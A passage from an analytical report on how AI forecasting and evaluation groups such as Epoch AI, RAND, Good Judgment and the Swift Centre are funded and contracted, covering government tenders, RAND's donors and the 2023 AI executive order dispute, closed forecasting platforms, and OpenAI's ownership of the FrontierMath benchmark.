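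Open competition also causes delays. Bids for the EU tender were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and FAR.AI announced its win on 2 February 2026, more than five months later. By then, any proposal that described the newest AI models was probably out of date. A small nonprofit also has to either pay the staff it would need for the project while it waits for a decision, or hire them in a hurry afterwards.

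Direct awards avoid much of the delay of a tender, which helps explain why officials like them for forecasting. A department that needs to understand a new model this month can hardly run a five-month tender. But the fastest purchases also tend to get the least outside scrutiny, both of the choice of supplier and of the question. The department could still publish the question after the work is over.

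Contracts can also end early for reasons unrelated to the findings. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) sets out the terms of Rethink Priorities' six-month cybersecurity contract, with a start date of 3 December 2024, but the parties signed it on 12 December. Officials cited "unforeseen delays in contracting" and added a break clause because they had not yet confirmed the next year's budget. From 28 February, either side could give a month's notice and end the contract on 31 March. A supplier that had hired people until June could have learned in late February that the contract would not fund them after March.

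The contracts' March end dates come from the British government's financial year, which ends that month for departmental budgets. The DSIT forecasting study ended on 28 March 2024, and the contracts for modelling consultants and Smarter Society were both due to end on 31 March 2025. A group with several such contracts would have to seek most of its renewals at about the same time each year, and its staff might be especially reluctant to publish something embarrassing to the department shortly before then.

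RAND's long-term agreements with American government sponsors give it some protection against pressure from clients. Most forecasting groups have no similar agreements, although a large grant such as Epoch AI's general support can serve the same purpose. A nonprofit that relied on one government contract to pay two of its five researchers would face a harder choice between criticising the client and keeping its staff.

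### Why officials may need privacy

Officials sometimes can't publicly ask the question they want answered. Suppose a regulator is considering three compute thresholds and wants to know how many developers each would cover. Publishing the request would reveal the options before ministers had agreed on any, and companies might time their training runs or lobbying accordingly. Epoch AI says it can't divulge details of upcoming regulation. If it insisted on publishing them, officials would probably ask a vaguer question or hire a consultant who published nothing.

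Private access can also improve the forecast. Officials may know about unreleased models, planned rules or security incidents that outside forecasters don't, and they will share this information only with people who can keep it confidential. A forecast that uses it may be much more accurate than a public one, and advising decision-makers may do more good than publishing a report they never read.

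These arguments justify less secrecy than governments can impose. Most of them stop applying once a regulation is public, because its earlier drafts are then less sensitive, and a group could release its estimates along with the options it considered. They also apply more strongly to the client's question than to the evidence used to answer it. Epoch AI's work for ARIA shows that a client can keep its plans private while everyone else gets the data. Some material, such as a detailed account of how an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon, should stay secret for longer, but a forecast of computing costs rarely needs to.

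Permanent secrecy also makes it hard to learn whether the advice was good. Some governments can score forecasts internally on closed platforms, but a private briefing may not include a numerical probability to score. If a group told a minister in 2024 that a capability was unlikely before 2030, and it arrived in 2026, the public would learn of the error only if the group or the minister admitted it. Other clients might keep hiring the group partly because it had advised that minister.

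## RAND and the think-tank contract model

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. It now spends about 100 times as much as Epoch AI and works on most areas of public policy, from health insurance to nuclear deterrence. Governments still fund most of its work. A forecasting group that wants government clients can learn from how RAND arranges this work, though some arrangements are only practical for an organisation of RAND's size.

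### Four centres with government sponsors

Much of RAND's federal work goes through four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which it runs under long-term agreements with government sponsors. Project AIR FORCE dates from 1946, and the Arroyo Center has served the Army since 1982. The National Defense Research Institute works for the Office of the Secretary of War (the Pentagon's central office), the Joint Staff and the Navy, among others. The fourth serves the Department of Homeland Security. All four produce studies and analysis, whereas some other FFRDCs run laboratories or engineer weapons systems.

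Section 35.017 of the federal purchasing regulations governs RAND's federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). An FFRDC can see government and company data that an ordinary contractor can't, including confidential material. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and can't compete with private firms for other federal contracts. For example, a centre advising the Air Force on which of two aircraft to buy may see both manufacturers' prices, so it can't also work for one of them or use what it has learned to win business. The ban on competing need not apply to the rest of RAND, which can still bid for ordinary contracts.

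A forecasting group that followed the conflict-of-interest rule for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) would have to turn down some clients. Epoch AI, for example, has worked for both the EU AI Office and AI companies that the office regulates. There is no sign that one job has affected another, but an FFRDC would probably have to choose between the regulator and the companies.

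The agreements last for years, but the money arrives in smaller amounts. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, lists a four-year contract from 2021 for the Army's centre, with an option for five more years and a ceiling of $452.6 million. The Army received one bid. HigherGov also lists a one-year Air Force order, worth up to $31.7 million, for RAND's "core plan" for 2025. The trade news site GovConWire reported an order for the defence institute under a contract that could reach about $985.6 million, with no money committed at the time of the award.

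A sponsor that disliked a study could therefore order less the next year without ending the agreement. Replacing RAND would be much harder, because the sponsor would need another organisation with cleared staff and years of knowledge of its programmes. The single bid for the Army contract suggests that few others want the job or could do it.

RAND has limited control over its questions under these agreements, and says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics. RAND's *About NSRD* describes the national security division's agenda as following the department's changing priorities, such as homeland defence and preparing for war between great powers. A researcher there might freely conclude that a weapon is a waste of money, but probably wouldn't be paid to ask whether the department should prepare for a great-power war.

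### Review and publication

To protect its conclusions, RAND has people who did not work on a project review the report before release. Reviewers can catch weak reasoning, and they make it harder for a client to get a finding softened because the author can't agree to the change alone. Review does much less to correct a slanted research question.

Publication also protects RAND. The organisation does classified research for the US government, but it says most of its work is unclassified and free to read on its website. Readers who can't see a classified report can still judge RAND by its thousands of public ones. A group that had only given private briefings would have to ask new clients to trust that its work is good.

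### Where RAND's money comes from

RAND reports revenue of $469.7 million for the year to September 2025 in *How We're Funded*, not counting money it passed to subcontractors or spent on research it started itself. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, copied RAND's breakdown for 2022, when the total was $356.2 million. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Source | 2022 | 2025 | Share in 2025 |
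|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Air Force, Army and other national security agencies | 151.3 | 184.9 | 39% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 55.7 | 72.6 | 15% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 54.3 | 58.3 | 12% |
| Other federal agencies | 11.6 | 18.4 | 4% |
| Individual donors and other contributions | 14.2 | 59.2 | 13% |
| Foundations | 18.4 | 32.2 | 7% |
| Companies | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1% |
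| All others | 46.6 | 41.2 | 9% |

RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but 71% of its 2025 revenue came from the US federal government. Agencies as different as the Army and the health department answer to the same president, and Congress sets their budgets, so a political dispute could affect all of this income at once.

Companies pay for very little of RAND's work. Its list of clients with projects totalling at least $100,000 includes Microsoft's Dutch arm, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Epoch AI, by contrast, often works for AI companies.

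Gifts and foundation money have grown fastest, from 9% of revenue in 2022 to 19% in 2025. RAND's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* show contributions of $96.7 million in 2025, up from $32.7 million the year before. The 2025 figure is higher than the one on RAND's funding page, possibly because it includes promises of future gifts. At the end of September 2025, one donor, not named in the accounts, owed about 68% of the $51.3 million that donors had promised but not yet paid.

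The accounts also show that RAND earned $335 million from services, or 60% of its total revenue of $555.7 million. Nearly all the rest came from government and private grants, gifts and investments.

### Research that RAND starts itself

Clients choose most of RAND's topics, so it needs other money to study questions that no client has asked. It uses gifts and endowment income for projects that are too new or too urgent for its usual clients. Contract fees can help too. The Army contract, for example, covers RAND's costs and adds a fixed fee, and an organisation can spend what is left of such a fee on its own research.

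RAND's board has also set aside $209.8 million of investments, and RAND drew $10.7 million from them in 2025. That was 2% of its spending, but enough to pay for dozens of researchers. The board can release more in an emergency.

Williams (2026), in *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, quotes RAND as saying that it first paid for its gun policy research with unrestricted gifts and "income from operations". After 2018 Arnold Ventures, a foundation set up by the billionaires Laura and John Arnold, paid for all of it. Williams, who opposes gun control, argues that this left little doubt about what the researchers would find. His argument doesn't show that the foundation changed anything, and RAND chose the topic itself. But by paying for the start of the project and leaving the rest to one donor, RAND made itself easier to accuse of bias.

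### Donors and AI research

RAND's main AI group is its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The centre estimates how much computing power advanced AI needs, studies AI's demand for electricity, and examines whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Epoch AI also studies some of these topics. RAND says much of the centre's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors".

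The largest donor on record is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Public pages describe at least six of its gifts to RAND:

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
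| 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center, later merged into the AI centre |
| August 2024 | $3.4 million | A forecasting platform |
| September 2025 | $10 million | Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

The gifts in the table total $37.9 million, and there were probably others. The five from 2023 and 2024 total $27.9 million, but Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $39.3 million for those years from Good Ventures, a foundation behind Open Philanthropy.

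Governments also pay RAND for AI work, but the only known price for a study of this kind, the £49,800 that Britain paid RAND Europe, is much less than Canary's gift. That gift runs for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, and averages more than $3 million a year.

Open Philanthropy gave the first five gifts for Jason Matheny, RAND's president, to spend at his discretion. Matheny chose the projects, so he was formally freer than a contractor. But Open Philanthropy explained when it made the first gift that it admired his earlier work on technology and security, including in the White House. Choosing a recipient on this basis could affect RAND's AI work even if the funder never asked to see a draft.

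### The dispute over the 2023 AI order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. Two months later Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had helped draft the order. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, described the concern as RAND's ties to a growing influence network "backed by tech money".

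RAND didn't deny taking part in drafting Biden's executive order. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND does research on important topics and shares it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). CryptoRank, a news site that retold the story, described an all-staff meeting in October 2023 at which a RAND employee worried that the link with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity.

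The worry spread to Congress. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quoted an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional, who described concern on the House Science Committee about a federal standards agency's plan to work with RAND on AI safety. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding documents. He alleged that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress a month before it was signed, and he cited $16 million from Open Philanthropy, the sum of its two 2023 gifts.

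Cruz overstated Open Philanthropy's link to AI companies by calling it their charitable arm. Its main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). So RAND was advising on rules for AI companies while taking money from a funder whose main donor owned part of one.

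None of these critics identified a finding that RAND changed to please the donor. Their better argument is about access. RAND says it doesn't advocate for specific policies, yet its staff drafted parts of an order on a subject that one donor was paying it to study. RAND could have answered some of this criticism by publishing its suggestions to the White House when the order came out, so that readers could compare them with the final text.

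Cruz's letter also attacked RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research related to misinformation, which he treated as support for censorship. The department had awarded them in 2021 and 2022, the second without a competition. Cruz noted that the Biden administration had frozen millions of dollars for such research after a public outcry over a planned government board on disinformation.

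The outcry was about the board, so the money could stop even if RAND's results were correct and welcome. Contractors can do little to prevent this through better methods or stricter review, and a long-term agreement only helps if the sponsor has other work to offer when it drops a subject. RAND would still have been criticized if it had accepted only commissions, since Cruz objected both to topics RAND chose with a donor's money and to topics its client chose.

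### A forecasting platform that closed

RAND also ran a public forecasting programme in which volunteers put probabilities on questions about technology, world politics and policy. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny founded, and then became INFER at the University of Maryland, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) announced the programme's relaunch at RAND that September, with the goal of becoming the world's leading crowd-forecasting organisation on US government policy questions.

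The programme has since ended, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative website is now a read-only archive, with totals of 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts. It includes 298 scored questions, their answers, and the crowd's forecasts over time, so anyone can still check how well the crowd did. Other groups that close a programme could do the same at little cost.

RAND's archive page doesn't explain the closure. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* describes the $3.4 million as a two-year gift from August 2024, and the archive was online by the start of August 2026. Coefficient Giving was also winding down its Forecasting Fund by then. RAND may therefore have closed the platform because the gift ran out, but it could have had other reasons, such as too little interest from officials.

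Three institutions ran the programme in turn, and none of them, not even one as large as RAND, turned it into a service that a government kept paying for. RAND still does research on forecasting outside the programme. RAND (2026) published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a paper for US government analysts on combining forecasting with the structured techniques they already use.

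### RAND and the 2025 cuts

RAND's accounts show $426.2 million from contracts and grants in the year to September 2025, almost the same as the year before, although the Trump administration was cancelling federal contracts across the government in 2025. Payments for services fell by about 5%, but an increase in grants made up most of the difference. When RAND issued the accounts in April 2026, it expected no significant contract terminations and reported that past terminations had not left it with large unpaid costs.

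RAND still laid off 192 people worldwide in October 2025, including 73 at its California headquarters, according to Casuso (2025) in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*. Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce* put the cut at more than 11% of staff. RAND described the decision as a return to the staffing levels of a few years earlier and did not mention federal cuts.

RAND's spending rose 17% in 2025, to $544.4 million, while its contract and grant income stayed flat. Its unrestricted funds fell short by $13.3 million before investment swaps and similar items. RAND seems to have hired for growth that never came, which may explain the layoffs. The federal cuts may be part of why its income didn't grow. The accounting year ended three weeks before the layoffs, so these figures don't cover what happened to its contracts afterwards.

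RAND had to put some effort into maintaining relations with even its long-term sponsors. Legis1, a site that covers lobbying, reported that RAND had used the lobbying firm Mercury Public Affairs on matters related to its homeland security centre. The arrangement has since ended.

### What a group of 10 to 50 people could copy

Review is the easiest part of RAND's model to copy. Four days of review add a tenth to the cost of a report that takes 40 days to write. A small group should pay an outsider to do it, because in an office of 20 people the reviewer's salary may depend on the client who commissioned the report. The client has to agree beforehand to let the outsider see the draft, and a government may refuse if the work is sensitive.

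A small group can also publish its results by default and ask for a specific reason, such as security, before it agrees to keep one private. This will lose it some clients. Publishing matters more for a new group than for RAND, which already has decades of public work for officials to judge.

RAND's way of paying for its own research would raise little money for a small group. The RAND board's investments equal about 39% of RAND's yearly spending. For a group that spends $5 million a year, the same share would be $1.9 million, and drawing 5% of that would bring in about $97,000. That would pay for less than half an employee at Epoch AI's average spending of roughly $240,000 per employee. Profits from client work may not add much either, since a 10% surplus on $1 million of contracts is $100,000. General support from a donor can pay for far more research of the group's choosing, but it makes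 the group dependent on the donor.

Smaller groups have much more trouble than RAND finding a sponsor with a reason to be patient. The Army received one bid to run its RAND centre, whereas Rethink Priorities had 17 rivals for its largest British government contract. A client with that many alternatives can easily replace a group that annoys it. Small groups are also more exposed when a contract ends. RAND lost about one job in nine in October 2025, but a group of 20 could lose nearly a third of its staff if a contract that pays for six of them ends.

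Classified work is probably out of reach for most groups of this size. They would need secure offices and staff with clearances, and if only two people had clearance, their colleagues could not review what they wrote. Federal contracts that reimburse costs also bring audits and negotiations over overhead. RAND spent $107.5 million on management and general costs in 2025, a fifth of its budget, though only part of that went on dealing with the government.

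A small group may do better working with a large one, as the AI testing nonprofit METR does with RAND on Canary. The small partner can supply specialist knowledge while the large one handles audits and paperwork. But the large partner usually signs the main contract, so the small one needs its own agreement on publishing. Otherwise, the large partner may already have signed away the small one's right to publish.

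## Companies that sell forecasts to organisations

RAND's forecasting platform closed, but several smaller organisations sell forecasts to companies, investors and public bodies. The best known, Good Judgment Inc., got its methods from research funded by the US government.

### From an intelligence tournament to a company

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research that might help American intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015 it ran four forecasting tournaments in a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by members of one competing team, describes how five university teams looked for the best way to collect and combine forecasts from a crowd. One question, from September 2011, was who would become president of Russia the following year.

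The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the project trained its forecasters to resist common biases and to use base rates (how often similar events have happened before). It also put them in teams and developed an algorithm that identified superforecasters and gave their answers more weight.

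Good Judgment Inc. is the commercial successor to the Good Judgment Project. In *Forecasting Services*, the company offers clients the work of nearly 200 professional superforecasters. Its subscription, FutureFirst, covers more than 70 questions with daily updates and written commentary, and subscribers can feed the probabilities into their own models. Good Judgment says users in finance nominate questions, so investors as a group have some influence over what the superforecasters work on, though no single subscriber decides the contents.

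Clients can pay for custom questions, and organisations can buy workshops to improve their staff's forecasting. Good Judgment lists no prices for FutureFirst or custom forecasts in this sales material, but it offers a free trial of the subscription and invites buyers to arrange a consultation.

### Other sellers

Good Judgment, Metaculus, Hypermind and Cultivate Labs are companies that sell forecasts to organisations. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting does similar work. The five differ most in who makes the forecasts.

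| Seller | Who forecasts | Known clients |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Its superforecasters, or a public crowd | Finance, energy, government, healthcare, charities |
| Metaculus | A public crowd | Investment funds, corporations, RAND |
| Hypermind | Tournament entrants | Open Philanthropy |
| Swift Centre | Its own team | British government departments, AI companies |
| Cultivate Labs | Often the client's employees | Companies, government agencies, think tanks |

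Booth (2025), in *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future*, described Metaculus as a San Francisco company that forecasts for investment funds and corporations. Organisations can also work with Metaculus on tournaments, as RAND did for a policy contest. Metaculus paid cash prizes in that contest, including some to students whose comments explained what would drive the outcomes. RAND planned to contact selected participants about becoming professional forecasters for its own programme.

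Few prices are public. The $121,124 that Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind is an exception, probably because a philanthropic funder has more reason than a company to publish what it spends.

Cultivate Labs helps organisations run internal prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Adam Siegel founded it in 2014, after starting Inkling Markets in 2006 to run such markets for companies and governments. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies roughly a 60% chance of the event. When employees are the traders, the client gets forecasts from people who know its business, but it has to persuade them to take part.

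The Swift Centre publishes some forecasts, including *UK Ransomware forecasts*, which covered how many attacks would hit British organisations and whether AI would make them easier to carry out. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch said the centre had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. Its executive director replied that it had not, and that it earned most of its income from direct projects with organisations that wanted to use forecasts in their decisions. Abramovitch accepted the correction.

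The Future Fund appeared to have spent $2 million on setting up the Swift Centre, according to an older newsletter passage reproduced in *Swift Centre For Applied Forecasting*. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed in late 2022, so the fund may have promised more than it paid.

All five sellers now face competition from AI. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that July suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. AI forecasters can also write out their reasoning for a thousand questions overnight, though Good Judgment says its human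 commentary lets subscribers "see behind the curtain" in a way that AI forecasts can't.

### From a client's request to a report

A software company with 3,000 programmers might ask a firm such as Good Judgment whether AI will soon do most of their work, so that it can decide how many people to hire.

If a client's question can't be scored as asked, the seller has to reword it. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* says a question team helps clients do this when they put questions to its public crowd. A good question needs a date, a threshold and a source that will settle the answer. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) is a typical example from the company's public site. It concerns a contest on puzzles that people can solve but AI models then found hard. It names the leaderboard that will decide the outcome and the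 day forecasting stops.

That question has a clear answer, but it would be little help to a company deciding how many programmers to hire. The software company might instead ask whether any AI model will score above 90% on a certain coding test by the end of 2027, or whether any of the ten largest software companies will report having at least a fifth fewer programmers by then. Forecasters might honestly give the first a 90% chance and the second 10%. A finance director who wants to freeze hiring would prefer the first question, and the head of the programming department would prefer the second. The client's choice of question could therefore affect its decision far more than the forecasters' skill.

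The seller then chooses the forecasters. The client may send them background material, which could be useful inside knowledge or a one-sided case for what the client already plans to do. If the client uses an internal platform, the forecasters may be employees with a stake in the outcome, such as programmers forecasting whether AI will replace programmers.

Professional superforecasters have no such stake, but their reputation rests largely on questions about subjects other than AI. Mellers and colleagues found in a 2015 study, which the Hindustan Times article describes, that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Their record on AI benchmarks is worse. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in his reply to Abramovitch that he had been "underwhelmed" by both experts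 and superforecasters, who often underestimated progress. A buyer should ask for the seller's scores on AI questions as well as its overall record.

Next the seller combines the individual forecasts. If five people give 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%, the average is 23% and the median is 15%. Either can be reasonable, but the seller should choose before anyone sees the answers, or the client could push for whichever it prefers. The client may also be able to choose when to take the number. Good Judgment gives clients who put questions to its public crowd a dashboard to follow the forecasting, and a manager could wait until the figure suited them before copying it into a board paper.

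Good Judgment finishes with a report tailored to the client's concerns. The client can influence the report's emphasis, though the probability should stay the same. The client can also decide whether to show the report to anyone who disagrees with it.

Outsiders can't score forecasts on questions they don't know about, and even a client that asks eight questions a year will learn little from the outcomes about the seller's accuracy. Other buyers have to rely on testimonials, which leave out predictions that went wrong. Good Judgment, for example, quotes the investment firm Man Group, which uses its forecasts, on a prediction that impressed it. Sellers could fix much of this by publishing every custom question and its final probability, without the client's name, a year after the question closes.

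### Government platforms that closed

Governments have also run forecasting platforms for their own staff, which gives some evidence on what happens after officials have the forecasts.

In 2010 IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched a prediction market on the American intelligence agencies' classified network. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, but one official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market.

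The market's funding expired in 2020, after no agency would take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint long-term assessments, agreed to run it and then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished product was outside its mission of developing new methods.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or the ACE tournaments. When explaining why the forecasts went unused, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to officials' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% pointed to difficulty of use or a lack of transparency. But the researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and people who have worked on such projects may be quicker to blame officials than the quality of the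 forecasts.

The evidence that the market beat ordinary intelligence analysis is also weaker than the market's supporters often suggest. Intelligence reports mostly use words such as "likely", so a 2018 study had five analysts turn the reports' judgements into numbers that could be compared with the market's forecasts. The analysts had already made their own forecasts on the same questions, which could have affected how they read the reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) argued that the study did not settle the matter.

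In 2022 the National Intelligence Council announced that it would try a crowd-forecasting platform again. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, welcomed the plan as a chance for change. The institute blamed bureaucracy for the earlier failures and pointed to Britain's success.

Cosmic Bazaar, Britain's forecasting platform, belonged to the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that it had 1,300 forecasters and more than 10,000 forecasts in its early period. By February 2023 it involved 2,000 people, according to INFER (2023), the American programme that RAND later took over. The two programmes asked their forecasters the same questions so that they could compare the answers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* shows that AI was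 one of the subjects.

In August 2024, the British government was still interested in buying crowd-forecasting software, and the Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers of off-the-shelf products to express an interest. By 2026, however, the Swift Centre's executive director was writing that the UK had closed its internal forecasting market, presumably meaning Cosmic Bazaar.

A platform that loses its funding after attracting thousands of forecasters probably has too few readers who would miss it. A large number of forecasters is a poor sign of demand for forecasts, since people can take part for fun.

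### Do sales show that forecasts are useful?

Abramovitch's main argument in 2026 was that donors should stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good, had spent close to $100 million on it, but he couldn't point to an important decision that had demonstrably improved as a result. He was a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, so he risked some status by making this argument. The $100 million is his own estimate, and his figure for the Swift Centre, which he reached by adding up entries in grant records, was wrong.

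A related argument, apparently from Michael Story, is that sales are a test of whether forecasts are useful. Thousands of organisations need to know what is coming to survive, so if forecasters produce useful information, some of those organisations should be willing to buy it. Executives may have personal reasons to ignore a forecast, but the owners keep the profits and should still want one.

Siegel's experience is the best public evidence from a seller. He says Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. He says those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because senior people ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. In his account, managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans and disregarded the rest, including accurate warnings about late products and overspent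 budgets.

This is a seller's explanation of why he lost customers, and departing customers often give polite reasons. Clients who ignored the forecasts also had little reason to check them, so the absence of complaints about accuracy could mean that the forecasts were good or that hardly anyone checked. Either way, it undermines the idea that buyers are good judges of forecasts.

Story's point about owners is stronger, and Good Judgment's work with finance clients is partial evidence for it. An investor who learns that an election is closer than prices imply can trade on it the same day and measure the profit. But in most large companies a manager decides whether to buy forecasts, and the owners may never hear of the offer. Selling to a government is harder still. Siegel says a seller may need former senior officials to get a meeting, and that months of contracting can then end without a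 deal. The Swift Centre's director says the Bank of England was interested in workshops, but that he couldn't raise enough money to last the six months its purchasing process would take.

High revenue can also come from customers who aren't paying for useful forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi, a large prediction market, and 37% on its rival Polymarket. Their customers are paying mostly for the pleasure of betting. Similarly, a company might buy a custom forecast about AI regulation to impress its board, or send staff to a forecasting workshop because they would enjoy the day.

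FutureSearch, one of the AI entrants in the Metaculus Cup, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting on Kalshi when its AI's forecasts differed from the market's odds. A firm that can do this has little reason to sell the same forecasts, so some of the best may never go on sale. Forecasts on questions with no betting market, such as whether AI will replace a particular company's programmers, are more likely to be for sale.

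Rosenberg objects that payment is the wrong measure for much of the field. He compares FRI with organisations such as Epoch AI and Our World in Data, a free source of statistics, which give many people a small benefit each. A published estimate of how much AI raises the risk of a biological attack could be useful to regulators, journalists and voters, who can read it for free and none of whom would pay $50,000 for it.

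He is right that weak sales are poor evidence about free public research, but his comparison doesn't provide the examples Abramovitch asked for of decisions that forecasts have improved. Rosenberg says that many of FRI's effects are confidential, including its work for AI companies, and that it has mainly shown the details to its funders. One public example is an Open Philanthropy call for better AI benchmarks, which was partly inspired by FRI's forecasting tournament on existential risk. Open Philanthropy also funded much of FRI's work, so this is weaker evidence than if an organisation that hadn't funded FRI had used its research.

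Sales to investors are therefore a reasonable test of private forecasts, because investors can act on a forecast quickly and see the result. A repeat order from a ministry or a large company may show only that the client liked the seller. Siegel suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. The software company could write down that it will hire 200 programmers if the probability is below 20% and 50 if it is above 60%. If it then hires 200 after a forecast of 70%, the seller will know that the client didn't use the forecast.

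## AI companies as clients

An AI company may buy forecasts for reasons similar to a software company's, such as planning its hiring, but it also builds the models that forecasting groups measure, and a good result can help it sell them. Epoch AI's client list has three entries each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one each for xAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's commission for FrontierMath is the best documented of these jobs. Epoch AI had to explain the arrangement publicly after contributors and researchers raised concerns about it.

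### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI wanted mathematics problems hard enough to challenge the best AI models, and had to pay mathematicians to write them. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

According to Epoch AI's January 2025 statement *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It also gets the solutions, except those for a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI keeps to itself. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

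OpenAI could benefit from its access to the benchmark problems without training a model on them. For example, it could run 20 experimental versions of a model on the benchmark and keep developing those that score best. Its rivals can see only a few sample problems, so they have to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems and solutions. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, later said that the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't verify either statement. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but Epoch AI would still have struggled to detect a breach, because AI companies rarely show outsiders their training data.

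Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It had asked OpenAI for permission to name it, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting o3 on 20 December. OpenAI said that day that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" in a footnote to its paper, but did not explain until January who owned the problems or could see them.

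For about six weeks, readers had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. When they found out, OpenAI was already using it to promote a new model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told critics that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

Epoch AI's own tests later ranked the released version of o3 third, behind a newer OpenAI model that scored only 15% to 19%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. This doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was dishonest, because OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December, and the benchmark had since grown from 180 problems to 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test, so it couldn't tell which of these differences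 explained the gap.

### What Epoch AI told the mathematicians

The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath signed non-disclosure agreements, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems, according to a post that The Decoder cites. Some might have refused to write problems for an AI developer, or asked for more money.

Epoch AI has given differing accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, wrote in January 2025 that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to much of the data. He said staff had told some mathematicians that an AI company was providing funding, without naming it.

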